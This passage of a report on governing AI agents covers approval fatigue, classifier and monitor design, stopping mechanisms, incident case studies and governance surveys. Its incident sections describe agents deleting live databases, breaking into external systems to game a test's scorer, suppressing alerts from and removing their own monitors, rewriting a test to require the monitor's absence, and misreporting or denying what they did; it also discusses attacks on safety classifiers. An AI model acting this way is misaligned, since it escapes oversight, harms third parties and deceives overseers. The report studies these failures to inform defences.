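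Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

### Fewer requests, better chosen

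Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day and two of them are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees them all and catches 30% of the harmful ones misses 1.4 a day on average. A reviewer who sees only 20 well-chosen requests and catches 90% misses 0.2, provided the 20 include both harmful ones. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much depends on the selection:

| Requests the reviewer sees | Harmful requests among them | Share of those caught | Harmful requests missed each day |
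|---|---|---|---|
| **All 400** | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| **All 400** | 2 | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 1.7 |
| **20** | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| **20** | 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| **20** | 0 | 90% | 2.0 |

The shorter list does better than the tired reviewer only if it includes more than a third of the harmful requests. It can also save time. Reading 400 requests for 15 seconds each takes 100 minutes, while reading 20 for three minutes each takes an hour.

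Simple rules, such as requiring approval for every irreversible action, can select some of the actions that people review. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would need approval for about three of them. But nearly half of the sample was software work, and an agent that emails customers all day would take many more irreversible actions.

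A classifier can choose which of the remaining actions a reviewer sees. In Anthropic's auto mode, a fast first filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by its staff's agents and missed 6.6% of risky ones. With those rates, the reviewer in the example would see about 36 requests a day and, at a 90% catch rate, miss about 0.3 harmful ones.

Other controls can remove the need for human approval of some actions. Singapore's GovTech found that approving its coding agents' commands was a burden on staff, so it let users run the agents in sandboxes, where some commands can run without approval. The manufacturer's spending thresholds also let small orders go ahead automatically. These make up 480 of its 600 orders a month, which leaves about six a day for people to consider.

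### Can a company tell whether its reviewers are paying attention?

IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes. A very low override rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thinking. A reviewer whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's also deserves a closer look.

The override rate is hard to interpret because the company does not know how many requests reviewers should have rejected. In the example above, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.5% of requests and the tired one 0.15%, assuming neither rejects anything harmless, and both rates look low. Response times can reveal a reviewer who approves a long order in one second, but a slow response may only mean that the reviewer was away.

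A more direct method would be to copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally plant a fake dangerous request that cannot run. If a reviewer catches six of 20 over a month, the company has a rough catch rate and can reduce their workload or change how the requests look. Reviewers would need to know that such tests happen, and some might resent them.

IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short, stating the risk clearly and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. Reviewers also need to know the subject, since an employee who cannot program cannot judge an agent's code. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to recognise where its agents tend to fail, for example with applicants with unusual careers.

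IMDA advises that the system should refuse an action by default if no reviewer is available. Anthropic follows a version of this rule in auto mode. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the process if it cannot ask anyone. Stopping this way leaves work unfinished. An agent that needs approval at midnight may do nothing until morning, so a company has to staff the approvals it requires or schedule the work for office hours.

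IMDA recommends these measures but reports no test of whether any of them helps reviewers catch more harmful actions. Anthropic's experiment supports IMDA's advice to ask for approval less often, because reviewers caught a smaller share of harmful actions as requests accumulated. The experiment did not test the effect of request length, written reasons, training or feedback on response times.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

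Auto mode shows what a company gains and loses when software takes over most approvals. It automatically allows changes inside the project folder and actions that only read files. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which first runs a fast filter. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again with more careful reasoning before deciding whether to block it.

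The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hidden instructions. Leaving these out makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but it also removes useful information. If the agent tries to delete a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

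The second stage reduced false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of risky actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up code changes is not permission to overwrite their history.

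Outsiders tested later versions of the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past it, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on the attacks Anthropic had not seen. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so that result is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

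Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment is consistent with this advice because it tested people on a long series of routine requests, not an expert reading one important change closely.

### Logs, alerts and monitoring agents

Approval covers one action at a time, while a monitor can look for patterns across many actions. IMDA suggests recording each tool call, the model's reasoning, and the exchanges between the user and the agent. Agents work too fast for people to read all these records, so companies rely on automatic alerts, such as the procurement example's warning about ten orders in an hour.

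The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that alerts based on unusual behaviour can miss harmful activity that looks normal, such as an attacker using a trusted agent's identity. IMDA notes that the agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either.

A second model can read whole sessions and judge whether the actions fit the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI needed this for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

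OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but it does not give a catch rate.

AINews describes a related system that OpenAI used for its internal coding agents. A separate model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and checked whether the actions matched what the user wanted. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If that ratio held for a company that spends $10,000 a month running its agents, monitoring all of them would add about $2,000 a month.

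Tests in 2026 found gaps in the automated monitoring of agents, so the absence of an alert does not show that an agent behaved well.

Deployers can also use a vendor's monitoring, but they need to check what it covers. OpenAI monitors some of the requests that companies' software sends to its models. Depending on how the software connects, OpenAI may be able to stop a conversation or only send an alert. Requests through its Chat Completions interface are outside this system, though other safety checks still apply. According to OpenAI, companies can receive the alerts on their own servers, and nobody can resume an API conversation once the monitoring has stopped it. After such a stop, the manufacturer would need a record of the orders the agent had already placed, so that a buyer could finish the job without repeating any.

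### Why teams of agents can be less careful

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents often acted less safely than a single agent running on the same model, even though each agent in a team could in principle catch the others' mistakes.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

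The goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, but the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 people. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from a team's results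 on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They used a language model to read the agents' records and found that, with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Agents tended to work only on the part they had been assigned.

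Across the models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 to 4 percentage points when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The link was weaker on the recommender task.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how the team worked. On the sepsis task, they found:

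| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| **Agents review each other's work, with or without safety instructions** | Did not close the gap |
| **Every coding agent is responsible for the whole system's safety** | Did not close the gap |
| **Coding agents must report safety concerns to the manager** | Did not close the gap |
| **Group chat** | Some improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
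| **The manager first writes a document on the system's safety requirements** | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| **One coding agent is the safety lead and may change any file** | Worked on three of the five models |
| **Safety lead and safety document together** | Reached the single agent's level reliably |

Giving one agent both the duty and the power to act usually helped, while making everyone responsible did not reliably solve the problem. Combining the lead and the document was also the most reliable approach on the recommender task, although an eight-point gap remained with Opus 4.6. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals. The results were similar with Opus 4.1, but most of the newer models had smaller gaps to begin with.

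This solution conflicts with least privilege, because a safety lead that could change orders, delivery records and payments would recreate the danger of a shared account. A company could instead let the lead block actions but not change anything. The study did not test that arrangement. Its reviewers could only send work back, and they did not close the gap.

All five models came from Anthropic, and both software tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal. Teams of agents may do better when there is no such conflict. The findings still give companies a reason to test agents as a team, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

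### What stopping an agent requires

To stop an agent, a company has to know which process to stop, give a person or system the authority to stop it, and use a mechanism that works without the agent's cooperation. A message telling the agent to stop doesn't meet the last requirement, because the model still has to interpret it and act on it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping the models OpenAI runs in research. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The monitoring system tells Control Room which job to stop. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which arises because the software temporarily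 stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that Control Room covers until the service returns.

An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make about seven more in 35 seconds. Cutting off the model also does not recall an email or cancel a payment that another system is already processing.

Noticing a problem and deciding to act can take much longer than stopping the process. In a September case reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone ended it by hand. OpenAI now halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was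 a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The manufacturer does not run its own models, so it can stop the procurement agent fastest at the tool gateway, which can block the agent's next call. It should also hold any pending payments and cancel the agent's credentials, although a cancelled token may work until it expires. Staff should rehearse these steps on a working day, with real orders in progress, because an untested procedure may fail when they need it.

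## Which controls failed in the incidents on record?

Between July 2025 and October 2026, agents deleted company data, broke into other organisations' systems and switched off safety alerts. Some were ordinary products doing routine work. Others belonged to AI developers or government testers, who had deliberately removed some of the usual safeguards.

### Company data deleted by coding agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent wrote and ran the app's code and could run commands on the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore them. Lemkin wrote on X that the restore worked when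 he tried it.

The freeze was a model control because it was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on X that such a deletion "should never be possible". He said Replit was starting to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. With the databases separated, an agent that made the same mistake would destroy only test data.

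Developers reported similar losses a year later. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that several developers said the model had deleted files and entire working databases without their consent. The entry attributes the losses to the model misinterpreting instructions and permissions. That can be only part of the cause, because an agent can delete a database only if it has permission to do so. OpenAI had warned of such risks in advance, but deployers still had to remove that permission themselves. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence about what went wrong in any one case.

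### A gym booking

An AI assistant in Australia was booking gym classes for its user. In August 2026 the broadcaster ABC reported that the assistant had made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

The Australian Signals Directorate treats the case as specification gaming because the agent did what its user wanted by a route the user had not approved. Two controls were missing: user review of the changes, and a restriction to stop the agent from altering a stranger's place in the queue. The Coalition for Secure AI identified the lack of such a restriction in its discussion of the gym booking agent described earlier.

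The directorate responded the next day by repeating its earlier advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, this time for individuals. It also told them to approve any action that may affect other people before the agent takes it. It told organisations with online services to scan their software for flaws and authenticate the people who use it. The advice to keep to low-risk tasks would probably not have prevented the harm, because booking a gym class looks low-risk even when the agent can affect someone else's booking.

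### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicines. The agent had internet access and lacked the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

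The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that investigators had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

Controls failed at both organisations. Nothing at OpenAI stopped the agent when it moved from searching for data to breaking in, and the portal carried out instructions from someone with no account or password. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until it reviewed old runs in August, and it sent its warning on September 10, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the warning until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

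Services Australia then fixed and hardened its systems. OpenAI had meanwhile begun restricting internet access in its research environment because of a larger incident in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had disabled the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. Many of the agents used the same credential for that service.

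Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

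About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check.

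OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. On June 27, an alert led them to an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that ending the test was unnecessary. On July 5, after another alert, they found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cyber testing on July 7, and the next day agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet.

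Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI then removed the package service from that research environment and stopped training the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits and has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing.

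California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The June 27 alert could matter to that claim because it shows what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack.

### A government test that reached a real project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller failure of the same kind in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test had no boundary to keep the model away from real people's work. The institute says no harm resulted.

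### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two incidents at OpenAI in October came from routine engineering. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes both.

In the first incident, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything there while searching. The agent could also change the settings of a monitor that watched for misbehaviour. When the monitor stalled, the agent decided that the rule about posting did not cover safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then reversed this decision and ordered the alerts suppressed. The second agent emptied the lists of alert recipients, so the monitor kept recording problems but no longer sent alerts to anyone.

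In the second incident, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to rebuild software to match an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work on, it softened the instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked, the agent denied removing the monitor.

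ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers "benign" over-persistence a possible cause but has no satisfying explanation. Tamper resistance failed because both agents had write access to the system monitoring them. That access would have been a flaw even if the model had behaved perfectly. Nothing stopped either run automatically.

OpenAI's first fix was to give its automatic reviewer, a second model, specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI had already expected the reviewer to block attempts to bypass security measures. It plans to go further by requiring a documented safety argument for the monitoring of each category of work and shutting down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

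### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole funds from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

That description doesn't establish how much the tool contributed. Tighter limits on the tool might have prevented the whole loss if the thieves had no other way to reach the money. If they did, those limits would have changed little, and the more important failures were in Binance's conventional security.

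### Sorting the failures

A dash in the table means there is no clear evidence of that kind of failure, not that the control worked.

| Incident | Architecture | Integration | Model | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit** | Test and live data were not separated | – | Ignored the freeze | Nobody had to approve the deletion |
| **GPT-5.6 deletions** | Software allowed deletion without consent | – | Misread instructions | – |
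| **Gym booking** | – | Agent could change other people's bookings | Took a shortcut | User did not approve the changes |
| **Medicare portal** | No limit stopped the break-in | – | Looked for a way round refusals | OpenAI noticed only in August |
| **Hugging Face** | Network limits had a way round | Many agents shared a credential | Tried to cheat the test | Staff let the test continue after an alert |
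| **UK test** | Agent could reach real projects | – | Attacked and deceived people | – |
| **October monitoring cases** | Agents could change the monitor | – | Treated instructions as permission | Nothing stopped the runs automatically |
| **Binance** | – | Attackers took over an AI tool | – | – |

In seven of the eight rows, the model did something nobody had asked for and the surrounding software didn't stop it. This supports the argument that a company should not rely on the model alone, but less than it seems to, because a model's bad decision usually becomes an incident only if the surrounding software also fails. Even if architectural controls stopped nearly every bad decision, the table would look much the same, because it would include only the ones they missed.

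Of the eight incidents in the table, only the Binance theft clearly involved an outsider taking over an agent. All eleven published attacks discussed earlier involved such a takeover, and prompt injection is the main subject of research on defences. A filter for hostile text would have done little in the other seven incidents, but denying the agent a permission would have helped in most of them.

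Agents also gave unreliable accounts of their own work. Replit's agent was wrong about whether it could restore the data, and the Astra agent denied removing the monitor. METR found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls to mislead the scorer in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated. This is another reason to keep logs that agents cannot alter.

### How far do these cases apply to ordinary companies?

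The agents in the Medicare, Hugging Face and UK cases all ran with fewer safeguards than customers normally have. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Companies that use the finished product should therefore see such behaviour far less often.

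OpenAI also has many more chances to see rare behaviour. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million runs would appear about ten times in a billion. A company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a year would wait 10,000 years, on average, to see it once.

The October cases are closer to normal business use because the agents were doing routine work and OpenAI already required automatic review of its internal coding agents. Replit's customer and the gym's user were also using ordinary products.

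For other companies, the developers' tests may matter most as a warning that someone else's agents could attack them. This happened to Hugging Face, Services Australia and the maintainer of the software project. Inventories and approval rules for their own agents could not have protected them, so they depended on conventional security.

### What case reports leave out

Incidents that a control prevented rarely become public, which can make a good control look bad. Suppose ten companies use tool gateways that stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and one company relies on human approval, which stops 60. If each company faces 100 such requests, the public record will contain 50 gateway failures and 40 approval failures, so counting only failures would make human approval look like the better control.

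Companies also decide much of what the public learns. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a group of its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community yet has a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

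This matters for interpreting how often OpenAI appears in the table. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four cases disclosed in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but took months to discover and disclose them. A developer that looked less carefully, or published nothing, would appear safer. When a prompt injection succeeds against an ordinary company's agent, the company has even less reason to announce it, which may help explain why the table contains so few attacks.

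Outside investigators reduce this problem but do not remove it. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing beyond the redactions it noted. METR also acknowledged weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators.

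The Hugging Face attack had at least five causes: impossible tasks, training that had rewarded shortcuts, a shared credential, a package service with unknown flaws and an alert that did not end the test. Changing any one of them might have prevented the attack, so naming a single failed control is partly a choice. Claims about what would have worked also depend on hindsight. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company improved that monitoring after studying this incident.

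### Incident databases and reporting duties

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect cases from many organisations. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and groups several reports under one incident, as its *Services Australia* page does for the Medicare breach. The OECD's monitor produces its summaries with AI, and they can be wrong. Its page *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists the cloud company Modal among the companies breached, yet states that no agents left OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents did reach the internet and took over an application run by one of Modal's customers, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The databases are useful for finding kinds of failure, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody knows how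 many agents ran without incident.

Developers also publish cases voluntarily. In September, OpenAI published its procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

Legal duties to report an incident usually depend on the kind of harm or the kind of company, and few were written with agents in mind. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must generally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. An intrusion like the one at Services Australia, with no sign that personal data was taken, might not have to be reported. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it does not cover companies that only use those models. The EU AI Act's reporting duty for deployers of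 high-risk systems, described earlier, does not apply yet.

Australia may go further. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not recognise this new kind of incident. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also intends "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

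A company can file a useful report by the deadline only if it has kept the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should contain and what developers and deployers should retain for investigators. The Decoder reports that METR's proposed questions for investigating misbehaving agents include which model was involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. A deployer can answer the first two from its inventory and change records. It needs full session logs to answer the others, and may need the vendor's help, because many vendors do not show customers a model's complete reasoning.

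## Do companies with such frameworks have fewer incidents?

There is no good evidence either way. No published study appears to have compared incidents over time at companies with and without a governance framework for agents. The available evidence is mostly surveys, many from companies that sell security or governance products, and studies of older certification schemes that resemble these frameworks.

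### How many companies have the basic controls?

The surveys suggest that most companies lack at least some of the basics. The closest figure on inventories comes from *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey report by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, which found that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Some of these companies may still keep an inventory, since a company often finds unknown agents because it has started looking for them. The survey also found that when an agent exceeds its defined scope, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically.

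Access limits are also far from universal. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, of which only 40% used access controls on their AI models and data. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) drew on interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025, and 70% of them said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would. Both sponsors sell access-control products.

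Other surveys covered organisations' ability to stop an AI system. Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Teams Can't Tell You How Fast They'd Kill Their AI* (2026) describes a poll of 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. More than half could not say how quickly their organisation could stop an AI system during an incident. Some may not have known because they worked in privacy or audit and would not be the ones to stop it. Kiteworks, a data security company, asked a more direct question in a smaller survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders, and 60% said their organisation could not terminate a misbehaving agent.

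Executives may believe they have more control than they do. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. In the survey, 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but only 21% of respondents could see what their agents were doing while they ran.

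### Where "one in five" comes from

The most widely repeated figure on mature agent governance comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries. In the survey, 21% reported that their companies had "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Deloitte, which advises companies on AI governance, carried out the survey in August and September 2025, so the figure is more than a year old.

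Deloitte doesn't give the question's wording or define "mature" beside the figure. In a later article, it describes mature governance as including clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records of everything agents do. Respondents may not have had this list in mind, and a company with a written policy and a committee might have called itself mature without any of these measures.

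The figure also covers companies that barely use agents. Only 23% of respondents said their company used agents at least moderately, and the rest used them minimally or not at all. A company with no agents has little reason to build a mature model for governing them. The share of moderate and heavy users with mature governance could be anywhere from zero, if none of the mature companies were in that group, to about 91% (21 divided by 23), if all of them were. Deloitte's published figures are not enough to work out the actual share.

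Papers that repeat the number tend to leave out these qualifications. *Context Engineering* (2026), a research paper, gives Deloitte's sample size but calls the state of governance "catastrophic". In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) credit "about one in five" to industry surveys but cite another researcher's paper proposing a maturity model, so readers would have to look further to find out who was surveyed.

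Other figures change when later sources repeat them. The Nexus Guard's *63% of Organizations Cannot Stop Their Own AI Agents* takes its headline from the Kiteworks survey. In that survey, 63% could not enforce limits on what agents were authorised to do, while 60% could not stop an agent. The difference is small, but the two failures need different remedies.

McKinsey's 2026 survey on trust in AI, summarised in the State of AI wiki, used a broader measure and found somewhat better results. It had about 500 respondents and put average maturity in responsible AI at 2.3 out of 4, with about a third of organisations at level 3 or above. McKinsey also sells advice on AI. Its results do not contradict Deloitte's, because its scale measures something different from Deloitte's question.

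### What IBM's breach figures show

IBM's study is useful because it asked about several governance controls two years running. The Ponemon Institute carried out the interviews, and IBM paid for the study and published it. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the results:

| Control | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict approval process for AI deployments** | 45% | 38% |
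| **AI governance technology** | 39% | 33% |
| **AI governance framework** | 39% | 33% |
| **Employee training on AI risks** | 36% | 30% |
| **Regular audits for unapproved AI** | 34% | 29% |
| **Adversarial testing** | 22% | 25% |

Over the same period, the share of these breached organisations with a security incident involving an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%. This does not show that weaker governance caused more incidents. IBM and Ponemon draw a new sample each year, so the figures do not show that any company gave up a control. Companies also used more AI in 2026, which would probably have produced more incidents even if every control had stayed the same.

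IBM reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The year before, in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), the figure was 97%. Neither figure alone shows whether these controls prevent breaches. If 92% of all companies lacked them, then 92% of breached companies would lack them even if the controls did nothing.

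In the 2026 figures, about 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and about ten of those had proper access controls. Across the whole sample, about 241 organisations used access controls on AI. As a rough comparison, if both questions about access controls measured the same thing, about 4% of organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 32% of those without.

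The two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing. "Proper" controls sound like a higher standard than any controls at all, and a company that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls were not proper. If only 15% of the whole sample met the higher standard, the rates would be about 11% and 23%, a much smaller gap. The sample also leaves out every company that avoided a breach of any kind, where controls may have worked best.

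The study also estimates that breaches at organisations using identity and access management cost about $226,000 (4.5%) less than the $4.99 million average. Emerging Europe points out that IBM looked at each factor separately and did not account for how mature a company's security programme was. A company with good identity management probably does many other things well, which could also lower its costs. The researchers also chose the sample by judgement, so they can't calculate a margin of error for any of these figures.

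### The survey that links access to incidents

Teleport's survey comes closest to answering the question for a specific control, which is limiting AI systems to the access each task requires. In the survey, 17% of organisations that did this had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 76% of those whose AI systems had excessive permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* quotes Teleport's claim that excessive permissions were "the single most predictive factor", ahead of industry, organisational maturity and confidence.

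The gap between the two groups is too large to be explained by sampling chance. Overall, 59% of respondents had experienced or suspected an incident. If the two groups make up the whole sample, that rate implies about 146 organisations with excessive permissions and 59 without, and only about ten of the 59 had experienced or suspected one. Least privilege could also plausibly reduce incidents, because an agent cannot misuse access it does not have.

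But respondents judged both the permissions and the incidents themselves. Someone whose AI system had just deleted a database would have good reason to say it had too much access, while someone with identical permissions and no incident might think the access was about right. The incidents also include suspected ones, as Teleport says 35% of organisations had a confirmed incident and 24% only suspected one. And companies that give AI systems wide access probably use them for more work, which creates more chances for something to go wrong.

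Teleport, which commissioned the survey, sells identity controls. The survey is still worth considering, but a company deciding how much to spend on least privilege should not expect a 4.5-fold reduction in incidents.

### Why well-governed companies can look worse

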